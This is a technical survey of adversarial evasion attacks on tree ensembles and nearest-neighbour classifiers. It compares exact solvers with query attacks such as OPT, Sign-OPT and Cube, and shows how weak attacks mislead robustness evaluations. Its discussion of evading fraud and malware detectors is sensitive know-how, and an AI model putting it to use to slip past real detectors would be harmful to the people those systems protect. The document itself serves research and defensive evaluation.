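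Veritas instead builds leaf tuples one tree at a time. It scores each partial tuple by adding the values of its leaves to the value of the best compatible leaf in each remaining tree, then extends the partial tuple with the highest total. These best leaves may be incompatible with one another, so the total can be too high but never too low. Once a complete tuple has the highest total, no other tuple can have a higher value.

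Suppose an attacker wants to know whether the label of (0.4, 0.1) can change within an l-infinity distance of 0.15. The input can reach leaves A and B in the first tree and only D in the second. The highest possible score is −0.2 − 0.3 = −0.5, so no adversarial example exists within that distance. Within 0.25, the input can also reach leaf C, and the tuple (C, D) scores +0.2. The robustness radius therefore lies between 0.15 and 0.25, and repeating the test with distances in between narrows the range.

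If time runs out, the highest total on the list is still an upper bound on the score. Veritas can find actual inputs sooner by giving less weight to the optimistic part of the total, so that it favours nearly complete tuples. It gradually restores the full weight as it finds better solutions.

Devos and colleagues tested Veritas on a boosted MNIST model with 50 trees of depth 5, targeting a particular wrong digit each time. Veritas found the exact minimum distance, to the nearest whole pixel value, in 99% of 1,260 cases. The distance limit makes such problems easier because it rules out most leaves. In a harder test, they replaced the distance limit with random limits on the features and used models of 25 to 500 trees. With 30 seconds per problem, Veritas found the exact maximum score three to five times as often as the method of Chen and colleagues, but many problems remained unsolved.

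### Attacking many inputs in a row

Researchers often attack thousands of inputs on the same model, and most methods start from scratch for each one. In *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles*, Cascioli, Devos and colleagues (2024) noticed that successful attacks tend to change the same features. In their MNIST and web-spam examples, fewer than 10% of the features were each changed in more than 5% of the attacks.

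The method first attacks a few hundred inputs and counts how often each feature changes. For later inputs, it varies only the features that changed most often. Fixing the others makes many branches unreachable, so the method removes those branches and runs either Veritas or the exact mixed-integer program on the smaller trees. Any adversarial example it finds also works on the full model, because the input follows the same paths in both.

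The smaller search can miss adversarial examples. If x₂ stays at 0.1 in the small GBDT, leaves C and E cannot be reached and the highest possible score is −0.5, so the search misses an adversarial example that exists on the full model. Cascioli and colleagues offer a mixed version that runs the full search whenever the smaller one fails or takes too long. In their tests, the smaller search missed 6.4% of examples on average while using about a fifth of the features. On boosted trees, the smaller search made the exact program 2.4 to 6.6 times faster, and the mixed version 1.6 to 5.5 times faster.

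The mixed version keeps the full search's guarantee when it checks whether an adversarial example exists within a given limit. But when it measures the robustness radius, an example from the smaller search gives only an upper bound, because a closer example might require changing a feature that the method holds fixed.

### What exact solvers can handle

When Zhang and colleagues ran the mixed-integer program on large boosted models, the average time per input varied enormously:

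| Dataset | Trees | Maximum depth | l1 | l-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 1,000 | 4 | 2.5 seconds | 29 seconds |
| MNIST, ten digits | 400 | 8 | 57 seconds | 6 minutes |
| Fashion-MNIST | 400 | 8 | 70 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Forest cover types | 160 | 8 | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
| HIGGS | 300 | 8 | 25 minutes | 52 minutes |

For models with more than two classes, the table counts only the trees for the two classes involved in the attack. The model with the most trees was the quickest to solve, probably because its trees were shallow. Solving took 2 to 13 times as long under the l-infinity norm as under l1.

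Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, studied the effect of size more systematically by running the same program with an open-source solver on forests of 5 to 125 trees with depths from 3 to 9. The running time rose steeply with the number of trees and their depth. Using a tenth as many trees made the calculation between 10 and more than 1,000 times faster.

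Whether forests are harder to attack than boosted trees depends on how researchers build them. In Cascioli and colleagues' experiments, the exact program reached the six-hour limit on six of ten datasets when attacking forests, but never when attacking boosted trees. Yet Zhang and colleagues needed only 21 seconds per input to find the l-infinity minimum on a HIGGS forest, against 52 minutes on the boosted model. Zhang and colleagues' two models had the same number of trees and the same maximum depth, while Cascioli and colleagues tuned each type of model separately, so their result may reflect differences in size as well as type.

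The most recent comparison is in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026), which looks for nearest counterfactuals. These are adversarial examples when the only requirement is a different label. The paper introduces CPCF, a constraint-programming method that replaces the separate variables for a feature's splits with a single number identifying the interval the feature is in. In the small GBDT, x₂ has three intervals, at distances of 0, 0.2 and 0.5 from the input. Leaf E requires the third, and the splits need no extra constraint to stay consistent.

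Khouna and colleagues tested CPCF on ten tabular datasets, using l1 distance and a limit of 15 minutes per input. With 100 trees of depth 5, both CPCF and the mixed-integer program of Parmentier and Vidal found and proved the minimum for more than 99% of inputs. On forests that average class probabilities, CPCF's median time was between 1.4 and 12 seconds, depending on the dataset, compared with 6 to 62 seconds for the mixed-integer program. Much of the difference came from setting up the problem, and the solving times were very similar. An attacker who sets up the program once and reuses it for many inputs would therefore gain much less from CPCF.

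A third approach represents the attack as a list of true-or-false conditions, with penalties for changing features. It was often the fastest for forests in which each tree casts one vote, but it became inefficient when trees returned scores instead, because the conditions then had to encode the addition of many numbers.

Khouna and colleagues also tested up to 500 trees of depth 5, and 100 trees of depth up to 8. They did not test the l-infinity norm or several hundred trees of depth 8, the size at which Zhang and colleagues' calculations took the longest. An exact attack may still run out of time on models of that size. Even then, CPCF and the mixed-integer program return the best example found so far and a lower bound on the minimum, so the attacker knows how much improvement may still be possible.

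## Why a query attack was called the state of the art, and the test on small models

Yang and colleagues compared their region-based attack on random forests with OPT, an attack that needs only labels, because they judged both exact attacks, their own and the mixed-integer program, too slow for forests. They wrote that OPT "seems to be the state-of-the-art for non-parametrics", a claim their own experiments only partly support. The remark already appears in an earlier version of their paper, *Adversarial Examples for Non-Parametric Methods* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2019).

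### What the claim rested on

OPT worked on more kinds of model than the other attacks. The direct and kernel-substitution attacks work only on nearest-neighbour models, and Papernot and colleagues' tree search works only on single trees. OPT ran unchanged on 1-NN, 3-NN, decision trees and random forests.

There was much less evidence that OPT was also the strongest. In the 2019 version, Yang and colleagues say that OPT is better than the Boundary Attack and the substitute-model attack, citing the OPT and ZOO papers. But both papers compared attacks only on neural networks that classify images, not on nearest-neighbour or tree-ensemble classifiers.

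*Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives the claim better support, at least for boosted trees. They call OPT "stronger and more general" than attacks that need scores, and used an l-infinity version of it on XGBoost models with 200 trees of depth 8. They also ran the mixed-integer program, and report that it took much longer than OPT and found comparable distortions. Two of the four authors had worked on OPT, so this wasn't an independent assessment.

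Later descriptions mostly limit the claim to label-only attacks. In the Sign-OPT paper, Cheng and colleagues call OPT "one of the state-of-the-art approaches" among hard-label attacks, which is narrower than calling it the best attack on non-parametric classifiers. The broader claim reappears in UCSD ML's *Adversarial Robustness for Non-Parametric Classifiers* (2020), but that is a blog post by Yang's own group about the same experiments.

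### The experiment

Yang and colleagues used nine two-class datasets. Six are ordinary tables or artificial point sets, with 2 to 54 features. The other three are image tasks: telling the digit 1 from 7 in MNIST, and T-shirts from shirts and dresses from sandals in Fashion-MNIST. To save computation, they used principal component analysis to reduce every image to 25 features, each a weighted combination of the pixels. A distortion of 0.1 in these features doesn't mean that any pixel changed by 0.1, so it can't be compared with the pixel distortions in other MNIST experiments.

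The models were small. The nearest-neighbour classifiers stored at most 2,000 examples, and the trees were at most five levels deep, so each had at most 32 leaves. For each classifier, the researchers drew 100 test inputs that it labelled correctly and averaged the l-infinity distortion that each attack needed.

On 1-NN and single trees, the exact region-based attack was fast enough to give the true minimum. The 2019 version has these averages:

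| Dataset | Features | 1-NN, OPT | 1-NN, minimum | Tree, OPT | Tree, minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| australian | 14 | 0.336 | 0.151 | 0.139 | 0.070 |
| cancer | 10 | 0.364 | 0.137 | 0.334 | 0.255 |
| covtype | 54 | 0.207 | 0.076 | 0.117 | 0.070 |
| diabetes | 8 | 0.112 | 0.035 | 0.133 | 0.085 |
| T-shirts and shirts | 25 | 0.162 | 0.034 | 0.182 | 0.114 |
| Dresses and sandals | 25 | 0.269 | 0.089 | 0.168 | 0.112 |
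| fourclass | 2 | 0.124 | 0.090 | 0.197 | 0.137 |
| halfmoon | 2 | 0.129 | 0.059 | 0.148 | 0.085 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 25 | 0.260 | 0.079 | 0.175 | 0.117 |

OPT's distortion was between 1.4 and 4.8 times the minimum on 1-NN, depending on the dataset, and between 1.3 and 2.0 times the minimum on single trees. Some individual figures differ in the published version, but these ranges are the same.

An attack that uses only labels should lose to one that reads the model and computes the answer exactly, so the comparison with simpler white-box attacks is more informative. On trees, OPT beat Papernot's search on eight of the nine datasets, though the difference on the australian data was only 0.001. That search reads the whole tree but ignores distance, so the result mainly shows that access to the model helps little when an attack uses it poorly.

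### The direct attack on nearest neighbours

Yang and colleagues reported that the direct attack, which just moves the input in a straight line, outperformed OPT on nearest-neighbour models. It needed less distortion than OPT on eight of nine datasets, for both 1-NN and 3-NN.

The 2019 version gives a different picture. There the direct attack beat OPT on only four datasets for each value of k. The covtype results show what changed. For 1-NN, the direct attack's average distortion fell from 0.320 in the earlier version to 0.130 in the published one, while OPT's went only from 0.207 to 0.199 and the exact minimum from 0.076 to 0.066. A slightly different sample of the data could explain the last two changes but hardly the first, so the researchers probably changed the direct attack itself. (The blog post lists 0.130 for OPT as well, but this seems to be a copying error, since it repeats the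 direct attack's figure.)

The published figures are the ones to use, but the reversal shows how much a ranking of attacks can depend on how a baseline is implemented, even one simple enough to describe in a sentence.

OPT need not have lost to the direct attack. Cheng and colleagues suggest several ways to start OPT, including pointing the first direction at a known example of another class. An attacker who starts from the direct attack's own direction, and keeps the best point found, can't finish with a larger distortion than the direct attack in the norm that the search minimises. This requires examples from the other class. The direct attack takes them from the model's stored data, but an attacker with label access could use examples collected elsewhere, though the direction would be less well chosen.

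The comparison also omitted an early version of Sitawarin and Wagner's gradient attack on k-NN, which had already been published. Yang and colleagues left it out because it worked only when the classifier compared inputs by the angle between them. They concluded that no consistently effective attack on 3-NN had existed before theirs, which was reasonable at the time.

### Where no minimum was available

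For 3-NN and forests, the strongest attack in the comparison was the approximate region search, whose results are upper bounds, as OPT's are. The averages in the 2019 version were:

| Dataset | 3-NN, OPT | 3-NN, region search | Forest, OPT | Forest, region search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| australian | 0.391 | 0.278 | 0.364 | 0.446 |
| cancer | 0.376 | 0.204 | 0.451 | 0.383 |
| covtype | 0.265 | 0.120 | 0.256 | 0.219 |
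| diabetes | 0.143 | 0.078 | 0.181 | 0.184 |
| T-shirts and shirts | 0.184 | 0.064 | 0.222 | 0.199 |
| Dresses and sandals | 0.279 | 0.111 | 0.201 | 0.246 |
| fourclass | 0.113 | 0.096 | 0.159 | 0.133 |
| halfmoon | 0.132 | 0.096 | 0.182 | 0.149 |
| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.264 | 0.098 | 0.237 | 0.244 |

On 3-NN, OPT needed 1.2 to 2.9 times as much distortion as the region search. OPT's gap to the true minimum is at least that large, and larger if the region search also missed the minimum.

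Forests were the only kind of model on which OPT was competitive with the region search, winning on four datasets and losing on five. The published paper also lists four wins for OPT, but one is a tie at the three decimal places printed. Another, on the diabetes data, is a difference of 0.003 averaged over 100 inputs, which is too small to mean much. On the australian data and on dresses and sandals, however, OPT's advantage was 18%, about as large as the region search's best margins elsewhere.

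Matching the region search doesn't show that OPT came close to the robustness radius, since both attacks could be well above it. The example commands that Yang and colleagues published with their code build forests of 100 trees. Such a forest has far too many combinations of leaves to check one by one, but the mixed-integer program can find the minimum without doing so. Kantchelian and colleagues had run it on a forest of 80 trees in 2016, and Khouna and colleagues have since proved the l1 minimum for almost every input on ensembles of this size. The l-infinity minimum could probably have been computed too, though more slowly. The experiment therefore has no exact minimum to compare OPT against on the only models where OPT looked competitive.

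OPT was fairly called the state of the art if the phrase meant the most general attack available in 2019. It was also competitive with the only other attack tested on forests. But other attacks were stronger on single trees and on nearest-neighbour models, even excluding the exact attacks on the latter.

### How much the norm could explain

Yang and colleagues measured every attack in the l-infinity norm, but Cheng and colleagues designed OPT mainly for the l2 norm and reported only l2 distortions. An l-infinity version existed, and Chen's group used it. Yang and colleagues don't say which version they ran. In the instructions for their code, they tell users to select the l-infinity norm, but all the example commands run region-based attacks, so the instructions don't show which version of OPT they used.

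If OPT was minimising the l2 norm, part of the gap comes from scoring it in the l-infinity norm. For example, a 1-NN model might have a boundary where 2δ₁ + δ₂ = 1, where δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes to two features. The nearest point in the l2 norm is (0.4, 0.2), which has an l-infinity distortion of 0.4. The nearest point in the l-infinity norm is (1/3, 1/3), which has a distortion of 0.333. A perfect l2 attack would therefore have an l-infinity distortion 20% above the minimum.

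On a tree, the norm matters less within a single leaf's box, because moving each feature just far enough to enter the box minimises both the l2 and l-infinity distances. The norm can still affect the choice of leaf. If one leaf requires changing four features by 0.2 each and another requires changing one feature by 0.3, the l2 distances are 0.4 and 0.3, so an l2 attack picks the second leaf. The first leaf is nearer in l-infinity distance, at 0.2 compared with 0.3. The norm's smaller effect on trees may be one reason why OPT came closer to the minimum on them than on 1-NN.

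The choice of norm can explain at most a factor of √d in the l-infinity distortion, where d is the number of features. If the l-infinity minimum is r, the change that achieves it has an l2 length of at most r√d. A perfect l2 attack returns a change no longer than this, and no single feature can move further than the length of the whole change, so the attack's l-infinity distortion is at most r√d.

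For two features, that is a factor of 1.41. On the two-feature halfmoon data, OPT's distortion was 2.2 times the minimum on 1-NN and 1.7 times on the tree. So even if OPT was minimising the wrong norm, it must also have missed the l2 minimum for many of these inputs. On the fourclass data, the norm could explain the whole gap on 1-NN, where the factor was 1.38, but not quite all of the gap on the tree, where it was 1.44.

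The limit is much looser for the three image tasks, at √25 = 5, and OPT's factors of 3.0 to 4.8 all fall within it. But the limit is a worst case. For a flat boundary facing a random direction in 25 dimensions, a perfect l2 attack would average about 1.8 times the l-infinity minimum, so the norm is unlikely to fully explain OPT's factors on these tasks either.

### Queries and starting points

The number of queries also matters, but the paper doesn't report it. In the Sign-OPT paper, Cheng and colleagues say that hard-label attacks typically need more than 20,000 queries for one input. This experiment ran OPT on 100 inputs for each combination of four kinds of classifier and nine datasets, which makes 3,600 attacks. At 20,000 queries each, they would have taken 72 million predictions. That would have been a reason to use fewer queries, which could have made a large difference, since using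 seven times as many queries on the HIGGS model had halved OPT's distortion.

The difficulty of the problem does not seem to fully explain OPT's poor halfmoon result. With two features, a direction is an angle, so an attacker could measure the boundary distance at every whole degree, using 40 queries for each and 14,400 in total. That is about half of what OPT used for its best HIGGS result, and on most inputs it should come very close to the l2 minimum. OPT ended up much further away, so it probably had far fewer queries or stopped at a local minimum. A local minimum is plausible because Xiao and colleagues found a threefold spread between starting directions on a boosted model.

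These caveats don't change the measured distortions, but the measurements cover only one configuration of OPT, with an unreported norm and budget. The best possible attack using only labels may come considerably closer to the minimum distortion on these models.

### What a weak attack does to a comparison of models

OPT's upper bound was looser for some models than for others, so it sometimes ranked them in the wrong order. A bound that was equally loose for every model would have done little harm, because it would have kept the order. On the digits 1 and 7, OPT needed an average distortion of 0.260 against 1-NN and 0.175 against the tree, so 1-NN looked about 50% more robust. The exact minima were 0.079 for 1-NN and 0.117 for the tree, which means the tree was actually about 50% more robust. The order also reversed on the cancer data and on dresses and sandals, so anyone using OPT to choose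 between the two models would have picked the weaker one on three of the nine datasets.

Judging a defence has the same problem. Yang and colleagues proposed adversarial pruning, which removes training examples until those with different labels are at least a set distance apart, then trains the classifier on the rest. They measured its benefit by dividing the distortion an attack needed after pruning by the distortion it needed before. They used the exact attack on 1-NN and single trees, and the region search on 3-NN and forests.

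On the australian forest, the region search gave an average distortion of 0.446 before pruning and 0.465 after, an apparent gain of 4%. But OPT had found adversarial examples for the unpruned forest at an average of 0.364, so the first figure was at least 22% too high. An error that large could hide a much larger gain, or a loss. Running both attacks on each input and keeping the smaller distortion would have given a tighter bound. OPT was most useful on forests as this kind of check on other heuristics.

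Sitawarin and Wagner found the same weakness in published evaluations of k-NN defences. All the defences they examined could seem robust under a weaker attack, but under their improved attack none seemed more robust than a neural network trained on adversarial examples.

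## How close query attacks come on large boosted ensembles

No exact minimum was available for the forests on which OPT looked competitive, so the gap between its results and the true radius was unknown. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues measured this gap for other attacks on boosted ensembles. They ran Sign-OPT, HopSkipJump, Cube, the approximate region search, their own LT-Attack and the exact mixed-integer program on the same XGBoost models, several of which had hundreds of trees.

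They used nine datasets for ordinary models. Each average covers 500 test inputs, or the whole test set where it was smaller (137 inputs for breast cancer and 154 for diabetes). On HIGGS, forest cover types, ten-digit MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the exact program was so slow that they ran it on only 50 inputs. The l-infinity distortions, in order of the number of features, were:

| Dataset | Features | Trees | Sign-OPT | HopSkipJump | Cube | Region search | LT-Attack | Exact |
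|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 8 | 20 | 0.083 | 0.078 | 0.080 | 0.113 | 0.059 | 0.056 |
| Breast cancer | 10 | 4 | 0.258 | 0.256 | 0.530 | 0.247 | 0.235 | 0.222 |
| ijcnn | 22 | 60 | 0.043 | 0.043 | 0.035 | 0.074 | 0.033 | 0.031 |
| HIGGS | 28 | 300 | 0.009 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.099 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Forest cover types | 54 | 160 | 0.047 | 0.074 | 0.036 | 0.086 | 0.032 | 0.028 |
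| Web spam | 254 | 100 | 0.013 | 0.023 | 0.003 | 0.051 | 0.001 | 0.0008 |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 784 | 1,000 | 0.480 | 0.277 | 0.143 | 0.963 | 0.097 | 0.065 |
| MNIST, ten digits | 784 | 400 | 0.195 | 0.117 | 0.056 | 0.983 | 0.029 | 0.014 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 400 | 0.155 | 0.065 | 0.038 | 0.607 | 0.028 | 0.013 |

On the ten-digit MNIST model, the distortion Sign-OPT needed was 13.9 times the exact minimum, compared with 8.4 times for HopSkipJump and 4 times for Cube. LT-Attack, which uses the trees' structure, needed 2.1 times the minimum. On a scale of 256 grey levels, the minimum changes no pixel by more than about 4 levels, while Sign-OPT changes at least one by about 50. Someone who tested the model only with Sign-OPT would therefore think that fooling it takes a visible change.

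The region search did worst on this model, at 70 times the minimum distance, although it was competitive on small forests with 25 features. It only searches regions that contain a training example. In a large ensemble on 784 pixels, those regions are probably so small that entering one means nearly copying the training image. Images of two different digits almost always have some pixel that is black in one and white in the other, so the l-infinity distance between them is close to 1.

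On the breast cancer model, which has only four trees, most of the attacks came within 16% of the minimum, but Cube needed 2.4 times as much. Four trees give a score with few steps, so the score may give Cube little guidance before the label changes. Zhang and colleagues warn that Cube can be unreliable on such datasets.

HIGGS falls in between, with a ratio of about 2.3 for Sign-OPT and 3 for HopSkipJump. The minima are so small that rounding affects these ratios, and the printed figures of 0.009 and 0.004 for Sign-OPT are compatible with any ratio from 1.9 to 2.7. LT-Attack and the exact program agree to the three decimal places given.

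### The number of features and the number of trees

The two hard-label attacks produced distortions at most about three times the minimum on the five datasets with at most 54 features, and at least four times the minimum on the four datasets with 254 or more. The number of trees predicts this gap much less well. Sign-OPT came far closer to the minimum on HIGGS, with 300 trees, than on web spam, with 100 trees, where its distortion was 16 times the minimum.

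Part of the reason is that estimating a direction from 200 random signs gets less accurate as the number of features grows. If the 200 directions are independent, the cosine between Sign-OPT's estimate and a smooth gradient would be about 0.9 for 28 features, 0.6 for 254 and 0.4 for 784. But the ratio is higher for web spam than for MNIST, even though the web spam estimate is better, so noise can't be the whole explanation.

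Another likely reason is that many small changes have to work together. Under the l-infinity norm, moving every feature by 0.014 counts as the same distance as moving just one by that amount. Some of these moves cross thresholds that help the attack and others cross thresholds that hurt it, so the attacker has to choose the right direction for many features at once. The label stays the same until the ensemble's total score crosses zero. Cube's queries return the score, which shows each partial improvement and makes the directions much easier to choose.

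Sign-OPT does even worse in the l1 and l2 norms, where changes to features that don't help also add to the distortion. On ten-digit MNIST, its average l2 distortion was 1.20 against a minimum of 0.043, a ratio of 28. In l1, it was 22.8 against 0.207, a ratio of 110. Sign-OPT was mainly built for l2, so the choice of norm doesn't explain its poor l-infinity result. The small sample for the exact program doesn't explain the gap either, because the l1 comparison used the same 50 inputs for every method.

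These figures give a rough idea of how many pixels each method changes. If a change affects n pixels, its l1 length is at most √n times its l2 length, so a perturbation with Sign-OPT's average l1 and l2 lengths would have to alter at least (22.8/1.20)², or about 360, pixels. A perturbation with the exact minimum lengths could alter as few as 23.

Tree depth may also matter. The model that separates 2 from 6 has 1,000 trees of depth 4, while the ten-digit model has trees of depth 8. Both use 784 pixels, but Sign-OPT's ratio is 7.4 on the shallower model and 13.9 on the deeper one. Gerlach and colleagues found that, on their larger datasets, smaller perturbations were enough to fool deeper forests, while adding trees had no clear effect once a forest had enough of them. If deeper trees create more small regions close to the inputs, the true minimum distortion could shrink faster than the distortion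 a hard-label attack finds. The nine datasets differ in too many other ways to show whether depth is responsible.

### What the attacks had to work with

Cube uses the model's scores and had 20 starting points per input, while the hard-label attacks had one. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages. More starting points would have helped Sign-OPT and HopSkipJump, but probably not enough to match Cube. On an MNIST GBDT, the restarts in BOSH reduced OPT's average l2 distortion by 24%. The same reduction here would lower Sign-OPT's l2 ratio from 28 to about 21.

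Cube also came closer to the minimum on random forests than on boosted models. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 100 inputs per dataset for the forests. On ten-digit MNIST, its l-infinity ratio was 1.9 for the forest and 4 for the boosted model. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratios were 1.1 and 2.9. They report no Sign-OPT or HopSkipJump results for these forests.

LT-Attack's remaining gap on MNIST reflects its rule of changing one tree's leaf at a time. Zhang and colleagues turned off the random changes that help it escape local minima, then compared its final leaf tuples with the exact ones. The starting points, found by a binary search along a random direction, typically differed from the optimum in 115 of the 400 trees. LT-Attack reduced this to 33. To reach the optimum, it would typically have had to change the leaves in about seven trees in a single step.

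### Running times

Zhang and colleagues compared running times because LT-Attack's steps have no natural equivalent in queries. With 20 threads, the average number of seconds per input in the l-infinity experiments was:

| Method | Breast cancer | MNIST, ten digits | HIGGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-OPT | 0.308 | 3.70 | 0.465 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.070 | 1.8 to 28.7 | 0.157 |
| Cube | 0.230 | 4.42 | 0.862 |
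| Region search | 0.0008 | 4.11 | 55.3 |
| LT-Attack | 0.001 | 0.237 | 0.036 |
| Exact program | 0.013 | 375 | about 3,100 |

(HopSkipJump's time on MNIST fluctuated. The paper has 28.7 seconds in its table and 1.8 in its text.)

On the breast cancer model, the exact program was faster than all three query attacks, so the owner of such a small model has no reason to estimate its robustness with queries. On HIGGS, LT-Attack was about 87,000 times faster than the exact program. The region search was slow there because it had to search through 10.5 million training examples.

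The paper gives the number of queries per step but not the total per input. Without the total, it's hard to say how much a larger budget would have narrowed the gap, or what these attacks would cost against a service that charges per query.

### Judging robust training

A loose attack does the most harm when someone uses it to judge a defence. Zhang and colleagues repeated the comparison on models trained with the method from *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, which chooses splits that still work when an attacker moves the training examples by up to a fixed amount. These are the l-infinity results for ten-digit MNIST:

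| Method | Standard model | Robust model | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region search | 0.983 | 0.690 | 0.7 times |
| Sign-OPT | 0.195 | 0.513 | 2.6 times |
| HopSkipJump | 0.117 | 0.389 | 3.3 times |
| Cube | 0.056 | 0.296 | 5.3 times |
| LT-Attack | 0.029 | 0.290 | 10 times |
| Exact program | 0.014 | 0.270 | 19 times |

Robust training increased the true minimum by a factor of about 19. A developer using Sign-OPT would have measured an increase by a factor of only 2.6 and might have decided that the training wasn't worth the trouble. A developer using the region search would have concluded that the training made the model weaker.

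Sign-OPT overstates the robustness of both models, but by very different factors. Call the ratio of an attack's distortion to the true minimum its overshoot. Then

apparent gain = true gain × (overshoot on the robust model / overshoot on the standard model)

Sign-OPT's overshoot was 13.9 on the standard model and 1.9 on the robust one, so the attack measures a true gain of 19.3 as 2.6 (19.3 × 1.9/13.9).

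The overshoot probably falls because robust training removes many of the thresholds just beside ordinary inputs. Those thresholds create the close adversarial examples that a hard-label search misses. Without them, the nearest adversarial example is farther from the input, and the boundary around it is easier to find.

The error can also exaggerate the gain from robust training. On the diabetes data, training raised Cube's distortion by a factor of 2.9, from 0.080 to 0.230, while the exact minimum only doubled. Cube overestimated the minimum by a larger factor on the robust model.

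The sample sizes differ between the two halves of the MNIST table. For the robust models, Zhang and colleagues attacked up to 5,000 inputs and ran the exact program on 500 or 1,000 where it was slow. This difference doesn't explain the MNIST result, because the exact minimum also rose about 20-fold, from 0.014 to 0.278, in a separate comparison that used 50 inputs for each model. On ijcnn, the difference in sample sizes changes the conclusion. With up to 500 inputs for both models, the exact minimum rose from 0.031 to 0.036 after robust training, but the main tables show it falling from 0.031 to 0.022, which makes the training look like a failure.

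When the exact program is impractical to run, computing a lower bound can still expose a misleading attack. Chen and colleagues did this in their verification work, using a query attack for the upper bound, their own method for the lower bound, and the exact program as a check. Zhang and colleagues list such lower bounds for up to 500 inputs per model. For the robust MNIST model, the lower bound averages 0.255 and took about 7 seconds per input to compute. Sign-OPT had already shown that the standard model's average radius is at most 0.195, so even without an exact attack, it follows that robust training increased the average radius by a factor of at least 1.3. With LT-Attack's upper bound of 0.029, the guaranteed factor rises to 8.8.

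### Comparisons since 2020

In recent work, random-search attacks that use the model's scores also outperform hard-label attacks when there are many features. Zhang and colleagues found that Cube beat HopSkipJump on seven of nine standard models and lost on the two with 8 and 10 features. Rajhans and Khawarev found that Square Attack also beat HopSkipJump on XGBoost, although HopSkipJump's small budget in that test probably widened the gap.

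Retraining models for UNSW-NB15 with Square Attack examples gave a benefit that again depended on the attack used to measure it. For the random forest, the index rose by 0.156 under Square Attack and didn't change under HopSkipJump. For XGBoost, it rose by 0.075 under Square Attack and by 0.081 under HopSkipJump. The forest may have learned to resist Square Attack in particular, or HopSkipJump may have been too weak to reveal a real improvement. An exact attack could have distinguished between these explanations, but none was run.

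Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, attacked a boosted model, built with CatBoost, that classified network traffic from two numerical and two categorical features. The unmodified version of HopSkipJump reduced the model's accuracy on 1,000 inputs from 99.3% to 18.8%, and the unmodified Boundary Attack reduced it to 31.2%. ZOO changed no predictions. The attacks had no distance limit. HopSkipJump succeeded more often than the Boundary Attack, but the median distance was the same for both of these hard-label attacks.

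Silva and colleagues combine several attacks into one robustness score from 0 to 100. The model scored 65, which they label "robust", when they averaged over four attacks adapted to tabular data. It scored 13 when they used only the most effective attack for each goal. The failures of ZOO, one of the four attacks, raise the average. Without ZOO, the same formula applied to their results gives about 54, which is only "moderately robust" on their scale. A tester can therefore raise a model's average score by including an attack that can't work.

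*Boundary on the Table* reports that its newer hard-label attack works on many kinds of model, including trees, but a high success rate doesn't show how close an attack comes to the smallest perturbation that would change the prediction. Zaro's score-based attack on XGBoost matched an exact solver's results, but hardly any malicious flows could evade detection within the limit, so even a weak attack would have matched them.

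Gerlach and colleagues tried LT-Attack while tuning robust models, but found its results inconsistent and used the exact mixed-integer program instead. In their exact measurements, the training method Zhang and colleagues tested raised a boosted model's accuracy under attack from 3% to 41% on a fraud dataset, but left it at 80% on a small radar dataset. They conclude that the method did not improve robustness, which appears to conflict with the fraud result.

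The ratios from 2020 therefore still seem to be the best measurements of how far query attacks are from the minimum on large boosted ensembles. Repeating the measurements with newer attacks and larger budgets should be practical on medium-sized models. Cascioli and colleagues ran the exact program on 10,000 inputs for each of ten XGBoost models, with a limit of one minute per input, and the full runs took between 8 minutes and 3.7 hours.

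## Query attacks on mixed-type data with real constraints

The attacks compared so far could set each feature to any number in its range. That works for pixels, but a payment record might contain an amount, a device type, a card type and a count of failed logins. An attacker who alters such a record must produce one that could exist.

### Values between two records

OPT, HopSkipJump and the Boundary Attack search along lines between inputs. Suppose a fraud detector stores the device type in two columns, with (1, 0) for an Android phone and (0, 1) for an iPhone. The point halfway between them is (0.5, 0.5), which corresponds to no device. A tree still returns a label for it, so the search continues and can report a boundary that no real payment could reach.

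Giving each device a number doesn't help, because the result of a binary search then depends on an arbitrary numbering. If the codes run from 1 to 8 in alphabetical order and the two ends have different labels, the search finds two neighbouring codes where the label changes, but numbering the devices differently would give a different pair. The attacker can query all eight values of one such feature, but five such features have 32,768 combinations.

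Numeric features cause similar trouble when a rule ties them together. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, attacked models for loan applications. The instalment I depends on the loan amount L, the interest rate R and the term T:

I = L · R(1 + R)^T / ((1 + R)^T − 1)

A loan of $10,000 at 1% a month costs $332.14 a month over 36 months, or $222.44 over 60 months. The point halfway between these two loans has a term of 48 months and an instalment of $277.29, but the repayment formula gives $263.34 for that term. An attacker who knows the formula can avoid this mismatch by changing only the amount, rate and term, then calculating the instalment from them.

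Counts have to be whole numbers, and rounding can undo an attack. If a tree sends counts of 4 or less to the left, an attack that stops at 4.01 has crossed the split, but rounding takes it back to 4, so the attacker has to raise the count to 5.

The usual distances also stop being informative. Flipping one binary feature gives an l-infinity distortion of 1, and so does flipping 500, so any limit below 1 rules out changing binary features at all. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation doesn't solve this. A binary feature's standard deviation is at most 0.5, so flipping it moves it by at least two standard deviations, far beyond the limit of 0.3 that Rajhans and Khawarev used.

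### Attacks that have to return valid records

The simplest remedy is to run an ordinary attack and repair the result. Rashid and Such (2023) tried this in *MalProtect* on a malware detector whose features record whether a program contains particular items, such as calls to certain system functions. They ran the Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and ZOO on a neural network, rounded every feature to 0 or 1, and reversed changes that could have broken the program. None of the repaired programs evaded the detector.

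Rashid and Such's own attack, which stays within valid values from the start, did much better. It uses only predicted labels and adds randomly chosen features from harmless programs. It evaded six kinds of defended model more than 70% of the time on average. Most successful attacks needed 100 queries or fewer, probably because flipping a feature from 0 to 1 affects the prediction much more than a step of 0.01 does. But the attack isn't designed to minimise the number of changes, so its query counts aren't comparable with those of OPT.

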